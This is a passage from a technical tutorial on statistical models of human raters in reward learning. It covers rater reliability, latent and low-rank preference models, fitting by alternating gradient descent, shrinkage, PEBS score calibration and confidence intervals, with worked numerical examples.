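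The choice of ψ₀ also changes what the coefficients mean. In the PRISM analysis, Liu and colleagues set ψ₀ to the first background variable and estimate a coefficient of 0.283 for ages 55 to 64. If ψ₀ were 1, this would mean that being in that age group raises a rater's reliability by 28% of the baseline rater's reliability. With ψ₀ set to the first variable, it means that the age group's effect on reliability is 0.283 times that variable's effect. If the first variable had no effect on reliability, no rescaling could give it the required coefficient of 1, and if its effect were negative, the estimated reward would have the wrong sign.

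This model needs only one comparison per rater, as long as the raters' backgrounds and the answer pairs both vary enough. But it assigns the same reliability to everyone with the same survey answers. If careful and careless raters share a background, pooling them still distorts the fit within that group.

### Reliability that varies with the type of prompt

A lawyer may judge legal answers well and music recommendations poorly. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) therefore gives each rater i a separate reliability b_ik for each type of prompt k. The pooled fit and the model with one reliability per rater are special cases of this model.

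The number of parameters grows quickly when each rater has a separate reliability for each prompt type. With 1,396 raters and 22 prompt types, PRISM has fewer than two comparisons on average for each combination. The raters are therefore sorted into 14 groups, which leaves 308 reliabilities to estimate and an average of 137 comparisons for each.

To fix the scale, they set the reliability of every group to 1 on the first prompt type. One such constraint would have been enough. The other 13 add the assumption that all groups are equally reliable on that type, which can be false. Suppose two groups have reliabilities of 1 and 2 on it. When the reward difference is 1, they pick the better answer 73% and 88% of the time, but the constrained model has to predict the same rate for both, and the best compromise is about 81%.

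One constraint is enough only if the prompt types share reward features. If legal and musical answers depended on separate weights in θ, we could double the legal weights and halve everyone's legal reliability without changing any probability. Features from a language model usually overlap across topics, but the overlap may be small. If it is, comparisons of one rater's reliability across topics are imprecise, but comparisons of two raters on the same topic are unaffected.

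### Raters who want different things

All three reliability models assume that the raters' reward weights are multiples of a single θ. Under this assumption, two raters can differ in how closely they follow the common reward, or one can oppose it, but they cannot agree about one feature and disagree about another.

Suppose Ann and Ben both give accuracy a weight of 2 per point. Ann likes short answers and gives length a weight of −0.5 per hundred words, while Ben likes long ones and gives it a weight of +0.5. Each pair of answers they judge differs either by one point of accuracy or by 200 words. When accuracy differs, both pick the more accurate answer 88% of the time. When length differs, Ann picks the shorter answer 73% of the time, and Ben picks the longer one just as often.

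No common θ fits both of them. If we fix Ann's reliability at 1 and fit one reliability per rater to unlimited data, the result depends on the mix of pairs:

| Result of the fit | 50% of pairs differ in length | 90% of pairs differ in length |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on accuracy | 2 | 0 |
| Weight on length | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ben's reliability | 1 | −1 |
| What the fit misses | Their opposite tastes in length | Their shared taste for accuracy |

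The same two people appear equally reliable in one dataset and opposite in the other. In the second fit, Ben's reliability of −1 wrongly suggests that he is a non-expert or adversarial rater. That fit also produces a reward that gives no weight to accuracy, which both raters care about most.

Forbidding negative values, as Liu and colleagues do for the simpler of their reliability models, doesn't solve this. With 90% length pairs, the best fit without negative reliabilities reproduces one rater's reward and gives the other a reliability of zero, which effectively discards that person's data.

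Negative reliability makes sense for a rater who misread the instructions and chose the worse answer each time. The Fisher information from a comparison is proportional to the square of the reliability, so such a rater is still informative, while raters with reliability near zero contribute almost nothing.

Residuals can show which explanation is right, but the analyst has to relate them to individual features, for instance by comparing how often a rater picks the longer answer with how often the model predicts they will. A residual is the actual choice (1 if the rater picked A, 0 otherwise) minus the predicted probability of A. Averaging a rater's raw residuals doesn't help, because the choice of which answer to call A is arbitrary. Weighting them by the fitted reward difference doesn't help either, because maximum likelihood makes that weighted sum zero for every rater whose reliability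 is fitted separately.

The first fit predicts that each rater picks the longer answer in 50% of pairs that differ in length, but Ann picks it 27% of the time and Ben 73%. The second fit predicts 50% for the more accurate answer, but both raters pick it 88% of the time. A rater who simply reversed every choice would not show this pattern.

With 20 comparisons from one rater, the standard error of an observed share near 50% is about 11 percentage points, so a gap of 23 points is suggestive. With 200 comparisons, the standard error is 3.5 points and the same gap is clear. If there is little data per person, the analyst can add up residuals within groups such as age bands or countries. This could show, for example, that younger raters favour longer answers, but not that Ann and Ben differ if they belong to the same groups. Checking hundreds of combinations will also turn up some large gaps by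 chance, so these are worth confirming on comparisons that were not used in the search.

### A few groups with separate rewards

When such patterns appear, the simplest response is to give each group its own weights θ_c. If group membership is known, this means fitting a separate logistic regression for each group. As with the pooled fit, identifying a group's weights requires that the pairs its members judged vary in every feature direction.

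If group membership is unknown, the analyst estimates the groups' sizes and rewards together. The groups have no natural order, so the estimates are unique only up to a swap of labels. The groups must differ in their rewards, and the data must record which choices came from the same person.

For example, with a single pair of answers, a model with two groups of raters has three unknowns: the size of one group and each group's probability of picking A. Two independent votes per rater provide only two independent frequencies, such as the shares of raters who picked A twice and who picked it once. Three votes provide three frequencies, which is enough. A model with features can use votes on different pairs instead of repeated votes on the same pair. If each rater voted only once, such a model could separate the groups only through the exact shape of the choice curve, so the result would depend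 heavily on the logistic formula being right.

Assigning a rater to a group takes a few of that rater's votes, even when the groups' rewards are known. In the 70/30 example from the previous section, a rater who picks B once still has a 40% chance of belonging to the majority that prefers A. After three independent votes for B, the chance is 5%.

A latent-group model is suitable when raters fall into a few distinct groups and the goal is to estimate each group's reward. It fits poorly when raters' tastes vary gradually.

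When groups or individuals have their own rewards, choices alone cannot separate a rater's reliability from the strength of their preferences, but additional signals might. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, add response times, which psychological models of decision-making link to strength of preference. They also prove that a restricted one-layer transformer cannot always learn a new rater's reward from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Ordinary logistic regression can recover a rater's reward weights from enough varied choices by that rater, although it still cannot separate strength of preference from reliability.

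### Individual rewards from shared components

Low-rank models describe gradual variation with a small number of components. Each component is a reward function, and each rater's reward is a sum of the components weighted by that rater's own weights. If the rows of a K × p matrix V contain the components, then d_i = w_iᵀVz. Ann and Ben fit this model exactly with K = 2, where one component is for accuracy, the other is for length, and the two raters have opposite weights on length.

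*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the components and the raters' weights together. It requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which places every rater between the components. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses the same approach but allows negative weights, so that some raters can dislike what others like. A negative weight on one component doesn't make someone a bad rater, because their other weights can still be positive. When K = 1, the model reduces to one reliability per rater if the weights are unrestricted, and to the pooled fit if they must sum to 1.

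The scale problem is more general here, because for any invertible K × K matrix M, we can replace V by MV and each w_iᵀ by w_iᵀM⁻¹ without changing any probability. This is why the parameter count subtracts K². The restriction used by Bose and colleagues removes some of this freedom but doesn't make the components unique. With two components, for example, all raters lie on the line segment between them, and any longer segment that contains the original one fits equally well. We therefore shouldn't interpret a component as "helpfulness" or "brevity" without further evidence. Each rater's reward differences can still be identifiable, but only if the data connect raters through comparisons that involve all the components.

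To add a rater, an analyst keeps V fixed and estimates only that rater's K weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which as few as ten comparisons were enough to estimate them. Bose and colleagues tested how well their model predicts new choices, both by raters whose earlier choices it had used and by new raters. The table shows the average of the two results and the number of comparisons per rater used to learn the components.

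| Data | Comparisons per rater | Pooled fit | Shared components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very diverse preferences | 45 | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Reddit summaries | 100 | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit summaries | 150 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The test on simulated users favours the method, because each user's preferences are a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is the structure the method assumes. The results on real raters are therefore better evidence. On the Reddit data, which came from only 40 raters, the method's advantage over the pooled fit halved when comparisons per person rose from 100 to 150.

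The improvement in predictions on PRISM is striking given how little data each person contributed, but it does not imply that individual rewards are estimated precisely. If two components differ by 2 on each pair, four comparisons provide at most 4 × 0.25 × 2² = 4 units of information about a rater's weight, so the standard error is at least 0.5. Because the weight lies between 0 and 1, these comparisons leave it almost undetermined.

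Background data can replace the individual weights. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, set

d_i = x_iᵀΘz,

where Θ is a matrix with one row per background variable and one column per reward feature. They limit its rank to a small number r, so that background affects preferences through only r combinations of features. With PRISM's 38 background variables and 2,048 features, an unrestricted Θ has 77,824 entries, while a matrix of rank 3 has 6,249 free parameters.

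Lee and colleagues point out that known groups with separate rewards are a special case in which x indicates a rater's group. Reliability that is linear in background is also a special case, with rank 1. So if a rank-2 model predicts held-out choices clearly better than a rank-1 model, differences in reliability cannot fully explain how raters differ.

Θ is identifiable only if the products of background variables and feature differences vary in every direction. Lee and colleagues show that this holds if backgrounds and feature differences each vary in every direction and are independent. In PRISM, independence is doubtful because participants wrote their own prompts. If only older raters asked about pensions, the data would not show how younger raters judge answers about pensions.

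The bilinear form makes it easy to apply the learned reward to a different population. Because the reward is linear in x, the average reward for any population can be computed from its average background. Lee and colleagues give the example of collecting feedback from college students for a model that will serve young children. The accuracy of the result depends on the data on people like the new users, and with no children among the raters it would be pure extrapolation. The model also assigns the same reward to people with the same background, so Ann and Ben would again be indistinguishable if their survey answers matched.

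### Smooth preferences over a fixed set of items

Some projects rank a fixed list, such as 50 language models or a set of videos, instead of scoring new answers. For this case, *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) gives each item j a short list of unobserved features η_j and each rater i an unknown preference function g_i. The reward difference between items j and k for rater i is g_i(η_j) − g_i(η_k). The functions don't have to be linear, so the model can represent a rater who likes medium-length answers best.

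Because the overall level of g_i is not identifiable, Fan and colleagues make each rater's scores sum to zero over the items.

The model would have far too many parameters if the preference functions could take any form. Fan and colleagues assume that these functions are smooth, so that a small number R of basis functions approximates everyone's choice probabilities well. With 50 items there are 1,225 pairs. If there are also 1,225 raters, the number of unknowns falls from about 1.5 million (one probability for each rater and pair) to 2,450R, or 12,250 for R = 5.

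Each rater must judge a random selection of pairs, and no rater may judge far fewer than the others. When the number of raters is comparable to the square of the number of items, the number of comparisons needed per rater grows with R, but only logarithmically with the size of the problem. If each rater's scores were estimated separately, that number would grow at least in proportion to the number of items. These growth rates don't establish whether 20 or 200 comparisons are enough in a given study.

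The method can estimate individual and average preferences, but only for items on the list. It cannot score a new answer, which is what most reward models are for.

### Matching the model to the data and the target

The available data rule out many of these models before fitting. The choice among the rest should depend more on what is being estimated than on how well each model fits. When a question has a right answer and some raters get it wrong, the target is a common reward, which a low-rank model doesn't provide even if it predicts choices best.

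The numbers of comparisons below are rough guides based on the calculations and experiments above. Where the table lists rater identities as optional, the analyst can fit the model without them, but still needs them for valid confidence intervals if some raters made several comparisons.

| Rater identities | Background data | Comparisons per rater | Target | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Unknown | Majority view | Pooled fit |
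| No | No | Unknown | Average or individual rewards | None; record identities first |
| Optional | Yes | One or more | Common reward | Reliability from background |
| Optional | Yes | One or more | Average or subgroup rewards | Known groups, or low-rank model with background |
| Yes | Optional | About 100, or fewer with a population distribution | Common reward | One reliability per rater |
| Yes, or known groups | Optional | About 100 per prompt type for each rater or group | Common reward, with uneven expertise | Reliability by prompt type |
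| Yes | Optional | At least three, preferably dozens | Rewards of unknown subgroups | Latent groups |
| Yes | Optional | About ten for rough weights, dozens for precise ones | Individual or average rewards | Shared components |
| Yes | Optional | Similar numbers of random pairs from a fixed list | Individual or average scores for the listed items | Smooth preferences |

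## Fitting the reward and the rater parameters together

The pooled fit is easy to compute because its likelihood has a single peak. When an unknown reliability multiplies an unknown reward, the likelihood may have more than one. Liu and colleagues address this problem in their work on uncertainty quantification, for the model in which reliability depends on a rater's background, b(x) = ψ₀(x) + γᵀψ(x). They look for the reward weights θ and reliability coefficients γ that maximize the likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing the loss, defined as minus the average log probability of the observed choices.

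### The shape of the loss

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss has no local minimum above its lowest value, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill in small enough steps approaches that value from any starting point.

With the reliabilities fixed, the log-odds b(x)θᵀz are linear in θ, so fitting θ is an ordinary logistic regression on the rescaled feature differences b(x)z, which is a convex problem. With θ fixed, the log-odds are linear in γ, so fitting γ is also a logistic regression. Its inputs are the background features multiplied by the reward difference, and the term ψ₀(x)θᵀz is added as a known constant.

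The loss is not convex when θ and γ both vary, because the log-odds contain products of the two. Suppose raters pick A over B 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. A reliability of 2 with a reward difference of 0.5 fits perfectly, and so does a reliability of 0.5 with a difference of 2. Halfway between these solutions, both numbers are 1.25 and the log-odds are 1.56. The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either solution, which is impossible for a convex function.

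Fixing the scale removes the tie between these two solutions but does not make the loss convex. Liu and colleagues prove this with an example of two comparisons, in which the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others when all rewards are zero.

### One step of alternating gradient descent

Since each half of the problem is convex, a natural method is to alternate between them. *Alternating gradient descent* takes a small downhill step in θ, then one in γ, and repeats. The two gradients are

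∇_θ L = −(1/n) Σ (y_i − P_i) b(x_i) z_i

∇_γ L = −(1/n) Σ (y_i − P_i) (θᵀz_i) ψ(x_i).

Here i indexes the n comparisons, y_i is 1 if the rater picked A and 0 otherwise, and P_i is the predicted probability of A. Each comparison shifts the parameters in proportion to its residual, y_i − P_i. Pairs with nearly equal rewards have little influence on γ.

This example uses a model with one reward feature, ψ₀ = 1, and one background variable x that is 0 for baseline raters and 1 for the others. The data are two comparisons, and the fit starts from θ = 0.5 and γ = 0, so every rater starts with reliability 1.

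| Comparison | x | z | Choice y | Predicted P | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.731 | −0.731 |

With a step size of 0.5, one iteration goes as follows:

1. The gradient for θ is −½(0.378 × 1 − 0.731 × 2) = 0.542, so θ moves to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.542 = 0.229.
2. The new θ gives the second pair a reward difference of 0.458, a predicted probability of 0.613 and a residual of −0.613.
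3. The gradient for γ is −½(−0.613 × 0.458) = 0.140, so γ moves to −0.070.

The loss falls from 0.894 to 0.767 after the step in θ and to 0.757 after the step in γ. The second rater preferred the answer that the model scored lower, so the fit lowered both the reward weight and that rater's reliability, which is now 0.93.

The formulas above come from the paper's supplement. The algorithm box in the main text leaves out ψ₀ and uses γᵀψ(x) as the reliability. Anyone who coded the box literally would give baseline raters a reliability of zero and ignore their choices. In the example, θ would not move in the first step.

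A finite-difference check catches such mistakes. The analyst changes one parameter slightly, recomputes the loss from its definition, and compares the change in the loss with the change the coded gradient predicts. Here, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.501 should raise the loss by about 0.00054.

### The convergence theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough data and small enough steps, the estimates after T iterations satisfy

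‖θ_T − θ*‖² + ‖γ_T − γ*‖² ≤ ρ^T R² + c log(1/δ)/((1 − ρ)n)

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n. The starred values are the true parameters, R limits the distance of the start from the truth (the paper calls it b), c is a constant, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1.

The first term is the error from stopping the algorithm early. Each iteration multiplies it by ρ, so if ρ were 0.99, 459 iterations would reduce it a hundredfold. The second term comes from the limited data, and more iterations do not reduce it. Because the bound is on squared error, halving the error from limited data takes four times as many comparisons.

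The theorem has three main conditions. The starting estimate must be close to the truth, within a radius that depends on the unknown parameters and shrinks as the number of features grows. The answers must also vary enough, and so must the raters' backgrounds. Both are already needed for the model to be identifiable.

The remaining condition is weak coupling, which means that an error in the reliabilities must not look much like an error in the rewards. The size of the Fisher information block that links θ and γ measures the coupling. It must be less than the smaller of the two variety measures divided by 6c₀, where c₀ grows roughly exponentially with the largest log-odds the proof allows. If those log-odds were 3, c₀ would be about 22, and the coupling would have to be less than 1/133 of the smaller variety measure. This condition is strict, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so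 the algorithm may work well even when the condition is not met.

Analysts can reduce the coupling by centring each background variable (subtracting its average) before fitting. When backgrounds are independent of the answers and reliabilities differ little, the linking block is proportional to those averages, so centring makes it nearly zero. With ψ₀ = 1, centring also sets the mean reliability to 1.

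The paper's simulations don't meet the theorem's conditions. They draw all five starting coefficients at random between −1 and 1, so the start may not be close enough, and they use normally distributed features, although the theorem requires bounded ones. The average error over 100 trials still fell as the data and the number of iterations grew. This is encouraging for a model with five parameters, but it provides little evidence about one with more than 2,000.

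The PRISM fit also differs from the algorithm in the theorem, because each step used a batch of 32 comparisons instead of all of them. Liu and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and number of passes using held-out comparisons. A fit with settings that predict well may stop short of the minimum, but the large-sample distribution behind the confidence intervals assumes that the algorithm has essentially converged.

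### How a bad start can ruin the fit

A small example shows what can go wrong. Half of the comparisons come from baseline raters, whose reliability is fixed at 1, and half from a second group with reliability 2. The true reward difference is 1, so the baseline raters pick A 73.1% of the time and the second group picks it 88.1% of the time. The data are unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

Suppose the algorithm starts with a reward difference of −1 and a reliability of −1 for the second group. The two negatives multiply to a positive number, so the model already predicts that the second group prefers A. To reach the truth, both numbers would have to change sign, and the fit to the second group would get much worse on the way. The algorithm instead moves the reward difference towards zero from below and makes the reliability more and more negative. With steps of 0.1, it is still on the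 wrong side after 10,000 iterations:

| Fit | Reward difference | Second group's reliability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 2 | 0.474 |
| Pooled fit | 1.42 | 1 (fixed) | 0.492 |
| Joint fit from the bad start | −0.2 | −9 | 0.556 |

The bad fit ranks B above A and makes the more reliable group look adversarial. Checking whether the gradient is close to zero may miss the problem, because the gradient is only about 0.003 by then. Comparing the loss with the pooled fit's loss does reveal it. When ψ₀ = 1, the pooled fit is the joint model with γ = 0, so a joint fit with a higher loss than the pooled fit cannot be the best one.

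Starting from the pooled fit, with every reliability set to 1, leads to the correct solution in this example. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) used a similar start for the earlier model, which has a fixed list of items and one reliability per rater. They set all item scores equal and all reliabilities to 1, and also suggested taking the scores from a pooled ranking method. They note that this start assumes most raters are trustworthy. Their convergence theorem has the same form and also requires a start near the truth.

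In their simulations, nine raters compared 20 items, and three of the raters were more accurate than the other six. With the largest gap in accuracy and the most data, the joint fit put 98% of item pairs in the right order, against 94% for the pooled fit. When all nine were equally accurate, both methods got about 97% right, so the extra parameters reduced accuracy little, if at all.

Another way to avoid the wrong side is to allow only positive reliabilities, as *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does for language models that act as raters. This assumes that no rater consistently prefers the worse answer.

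For a real dataset, a sensible routine combines several checks:

- Run the algorithm from the pooled fit and from perhaps ten or twenty random starts.
- Keep the solution with the lowest loss, and make sure that it is no higher than the pooled fit's.
- Continue until both gradients, computed on all the data, are close to zero and further iterations no longer change the reward differences of interest.
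- Compare the reward differences from the starts that reach the lowest loss. If they disagree, the data may not identify the parameters.

Agreement between the starts makes a bad solution less likely but cannot rule it out.

### Shrinkage for raters with few judgements

Even a perfect optimizer cannot rescue an estimate based on five comparisons. When each rater has a separate parameter, the usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each rater's estimate towards the population mean:

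shrunken estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × population mean, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true parameter across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate. The rater's own estimate has an expected squared error of V, while using the population mean for a randomly chosen rater gives an expected squared error of τ². The value of ω above minimizes the expected squared error of the weighted average, which is ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ².

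Suppose reliabilities have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so τ² = 0.25. A rater whose estimate is 2 with a standard error of 0.5, which is typical after about 20 comparisons, has V = 0.25 and ω = 0.5. The shrunken estimate is 1.5, and the typical error falls from 0.5 to 0.35. With a standard error of 0.2, ω would be 0.86 and the estimate would shrink only to 1.86.

The analyst also has to estimate τ². The individual estimates vary more than the true values because they include sampling error. A simple method is to subtract the average V from the variance of the individual estimates, using zero if the result is negative.

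The weighted average does not work when a rater's own estimate is infinite, as it is after a perfect record. The analyst can instead add to the total negative log-likelihood a penalty of (b_i − mean)²/(2τ²) for each rater. This amounts to assuming that reliabilities follow a normal distribution. Each half of the problem stays convex. For a rater who chose correctly in all five comparisons with a reward difference of 1, the penalized estimate is 1.27.

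Shrinkage reduces the average error across raters, but it biases the estimates for unusual ones. A rater with a true reliability of 2 who has made few comparisons will tend to get an estimate too close to the average.

### PEBS: calibrating scores for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to raters' scores instead of their comparisons. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, where "empirical Bayes" means that the data supply the population distribution. The model for the score that rater j gives an answer with reward r is

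score = α_j r + β_j + noise.

The slope α_j is how many points rater j's score rises per unit of reward, and the offset β_j measures how generously or harshly they score. The slope is similar to reliability but not the same, because a consistent rater who uses only the middle of the scale has a small slope.

Raj first trained one reward model on pooled PRISM comparisons, using the language model Qwen2.5-7B as its base. He kept this reward model fixed while he fitted a separate straight line to each rater's scores by least squares and then shrank the slopes and offsets towards their population means.

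On PRISM's 100-point scale, the estimated rater offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5. With these values, the weight on a rater's own offset is 0.56 after six scores and 0.91 after 49, which is about the average number of scores per participant.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 participants by predicting scores that he had left out of the fitting:

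| Calibration | Typical error, in points | Change from one line for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | 0 |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

The errors are root mean squares. Most of the improvement comes from giving each rater a separate line, and shrinkage reduces the error by another 0.4 points. Shrinkage matters more when data are scarce. Without it, separate lines needed about 20 scores per rater to match the single line, while shrunken lines did better than the single line with five or more. With around three scores, the shrunken lines did worse than the single line, so Raj recommends waiting until a rater has five.

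The improvement falls to 5.9% when the test leaves out whole conversations, which is closer to real use. P-GenRM, a competing method that groups users around learned prototypes, reaches 8.1% on that test but needs extra computation for each prediction. Although calibration reduced the average error, it increased the error for 28.1% of raters and reduced it for the other 71.9%.

Raj also checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency explained the differences between raters. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance. If slopes are a reasonable guide to reliability, models that predict reliability from background miss most of the variation among PRISM's raters.

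### Why PEBS leaves the ranking unchanged

For any one rater, the calibrated difference between two answers is α_j(r_A − r_B), because the offset cancels. A positive slope doesn't change the sign of this difference, so the calibrated scores of any rater with a positive slope rank the answers in the same order as the shared reward model. One of the 1,394 shrunken slopes was slightly negative, but the share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% with and without shrinkage.

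PEBS therefore cannot help with best-of-N sampling or represent people who prefer different answers. Much of what it corrects also doesn't affect comparisons. Shrinking only the offsets gave a 7.5% improvement, and shrinking only the slopes gave 0.7%. The gain from offsets appeared even after Raj randomly shuffled the rewards, because knowing that someone scores generously helps predict their scores even when the reward model is useless.

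The slopes can still improve predicted probabilities by making them more or less extreme. The average loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but the median change was near zero, so most of the improvement came from a minority of raters.

### Where PEBS failed to transfer

The method improved predictions with all three base models Raj tried on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful answers were. The failures occurred on HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters. Raj treated its five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters, and trained reward models on coherence scores alone. The table shows the resulting reduction in error on coherence.

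| Base model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20%, not clearly different from zero |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% |

A reduction of −171% means the error was 2.7 times as large as with a single line. When Raj trained the same base models on verbosity instead, the error on coherence fell by 42% to 43% for all four, so the base models alone do not explain the failures. In the two failed cases, the reward models gave nearly the same score to every answer. This may partly explain the failures, because a slope is hard to estimate when the reward barely varies, but Raj does not claim to have established the cause.

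These results show that calibration can fail badly when the reward model is poor, but not how often it fails with real raters, because criteria were used in place of people. The spread of the reward model's scores is easy to check before fitting any lines.

The type of score also matters. Raj derived a formula that uses a small pilot study to predict the improvement, and it was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets with continuous scores. On MultiPref, where people express preferences on a five-point scale, it predicted an improvement of 18.0%, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. The formula and the shrinkage weights both rely on roughly normal variation, which a five-point scale does not provide.

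## Computing confidence intervals for rewards and reward differences

When only one quantity is unknown, its standard error is one over the square root of the Fisher information. A joint fit estimates both the reward weights θ and the reliability coefficients γ, and errors in one can offset errors in the other. If the rewards are slightly too large and the reliabilities slightly too small, the model predicts almost the same choices, so an interval for a reward has to allow for uncertainty in the reliabilities. In their work on uncertainty quantification, Liu and colleagues derive such an interval for the model in which reliability depends on a rater's background, b(x) = ψ₀(x) + γᵀψ(x).

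### Effective information about the reward

The calculation starts from the average information per comparison, which has three blocks:

I_θθ = average of P(1 − P) b(x)² zzᵀ

I_γγ = average of P(1 − P) (θᵀz)² ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ

I_θγ = average of P(1 − P) b(x) (θᵀz) zψ(x)ᵀ.

I_θθ is the information we would have about the reward weights if we knew the reliabilities. I_γγ is the information we would have about the reliability coefficients if we knew the rewards. I_θγ measures how much the two overlap.

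Suppose for simplicity that θ and γ are single numbers. Moving them away from the best fit by u and w lowers the log-likelihood by about

(n/2)(I_θθ u² + 2 I_θγ uw + I_γγ w²).

If we knew γ, w would be 0 and only the first term would count. When γ is unknown, it can move to make up for an error in θ. The move that best preserves the fit is w = −(I_θγ/I_γγ)u, and the log-likelihood then falls by only (n/2)(I_θθ − I_θγ²/I_γγ)u². The expression in brackets is the *effective information* about θ. With many weights and coefficients, it becomes the matrix

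Ĩ = I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ,

where I_γθ is the transpose of I_θγ. To compute an interval, an analyst takes four steps:

1. Fit the joint model until the algorithm has converged.
2. Compute P, b(x) and θᵀz for every comparison at the fitted values, and average over the comparisons to estimate the three blocks.
3. Calculate the effective information and invert it. Call the result S.
4. For an answer with features φ, report the estimated reward plus or minus 1.96 × √(φᵀSφ/n).

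For example, if I_θθ = 0.20, I_γγ = 0.10, I_θγ = 0.08 and n = 400, the effective information is 0.20 − 0.08²/0.10 = 0.136, and the 95% interval for θ has a half-width of 1.96/√(400 × 0.136) = 0.27. If we knew the reliabilities, the half-width would be 1.96/√(400 × 0.20) = 0.22, so estimating them widens the interval by about a fifth.

More overlap can widen the interval much further. If I_θγ were 0.14, the effective information would be only 0.004 and the half-width 1.55. At 0.141 the effective information reaches zero, and the data no longer determine θ. Liu and colleagues assume that this does not happen. In practice, a very small eigenvalue of the estimated matrix is a sign that some combination of weights is close to unidentifiable. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes such a matrix invertible but also makes the interval narrower than the data justify.

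### The cost depends on the reference rater

The numbers in the example are close to those for one pair of answers with a reward difference of 1, compared by raters who all have reliability 1. The background variable x is 1 for 45% of the raters, 0 for 50% and −1 for 5%, and ψ₀ = 1. The analyst does not know that γ is zero and has to estimate it.

With this coding, θ is the reward difference for a rater with x = 0. Centring x, whose average is 0.4, makes I_θγ zero and brings the half-width back to 0.22. The interval is narrower because θ is now the reward difference for a rater with an average background, which we can estimate more precisely from the same choices.

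### Reliability can also add information

Liu and colleagues compare their variance with that of a model in which all raters are alike, and note that the subtracted term makes theirs larger. This increase comes from having to estimate reliability. The reliabilities themselves also change I_θθ, sometimes enough to outweigh the increase. A comparison by a rater with reliability b carries b²P(1 − P) units of information about the reward difference. For a difference of 1, this is 0.01 at a reliability of 0.2, 0.20 at 1 and 0.42 at 2. It falls to 0.17 at a reliability of 5, because such a rater picks the better answer 99.3% of the time and the outcome is nearly certain in advance.

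The next table separates the two effects for 400 comparisons of one pair with a reward difference of 1.

| Raters | Reliabilities | Information per comparison | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have reliability 1 | Known | 0.197 | 0.22 |
| Half have 1, half have 2 | Known | 0.308 | 0.18 |
| Half have 1, half have 2 | Second group's estimated | 0.098 | 0.31 |

In the last row, all the information comes from the baseline half. The second group's choices identify only the product of its reliability and the reward difference, so with a single pair they add no information about the difference itself. With several reward features, those choices help determine the ratios between the weights, such as how much accuracy matters relative to length, but only the baseline raters' choices provide information about the weights' overall scale.

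### Intervals for reliability

Swapping the roles of θ and γ gives the effective information about the reliability coefficients, I_γγ − I_γθ I_θθ⁻¹ I_θγ. In the scalar example this is 0.10 − 0.08²/0.20 = 0.068, and the half-width for γ is 0.38. Pairs of nearly equal answers add little to I_γγ, so even a large dataset of such pairs can produce very wide intervals for γ.

A coefficient interval that excludes zero is evidence that the corresponding raters follow the fitted reward more closely or less closely than otherwise similar raters, but it does not rule out that they want something different. With 37 coefficients and no real differences, about two intervals would exclude zero by chance.

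The reward difference behind one rater's choices, b(x)θᵀz, depends on both θ and γ. Its standard error therefore depends on the covariance between the two estimates, which comes from inverting the whole information matrix. In the scalar example, the errors in θ and γ have a correlation of −0.57. For a rater with x = 1, the standard error of the product is 0.16, but ignoring the correlation would give 0.23.

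### When the large-sample formula applies

Liu and colleagues prove that the coverage of these intervals approaches the nominal level as the number of comparisons grows, if the number of parameters stays fixed and the comparisons are independent. Their PRISM model has 2,085 parameters and only about 16 training comparisons per parameter, so it is unclear how well the theorem describes its intervals.

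The algorithm must also run long enough that nρ^T → 0, where ρ is again the factor by which each iteration shrinks the squared error. If ρ were 0.99, bringing nρ^T below 0.01 with 42,306 comparisons would take about 1,500 iterations. Larger datasets need more iterations because their sampling error is smaller.

A useful check is to compute the information a second time by automatic differentiation of the loss. This gives the actual curvature, which has an additional term in the block linking θ and γ, made up of the residuals y − P. If the model is right, this term averages out to about zero, so a large discrepancy between the two versions suggests that the fit has not converged or that the model is wrong.

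Independence fails whenever a dataset contains several comparisons from one rater. It fails even within a single judgement, if the analyst splits a ranking into pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive the correct large-sample variance for that case. It has the form

A⁻¹GA⁻¹,

where A is the information the analyst would compute by treating the pairs as independent, and G is the actual variance of the gradient from one ranking. When the pairs really are independent, G equals A and the formula reduces to A⁻¹.

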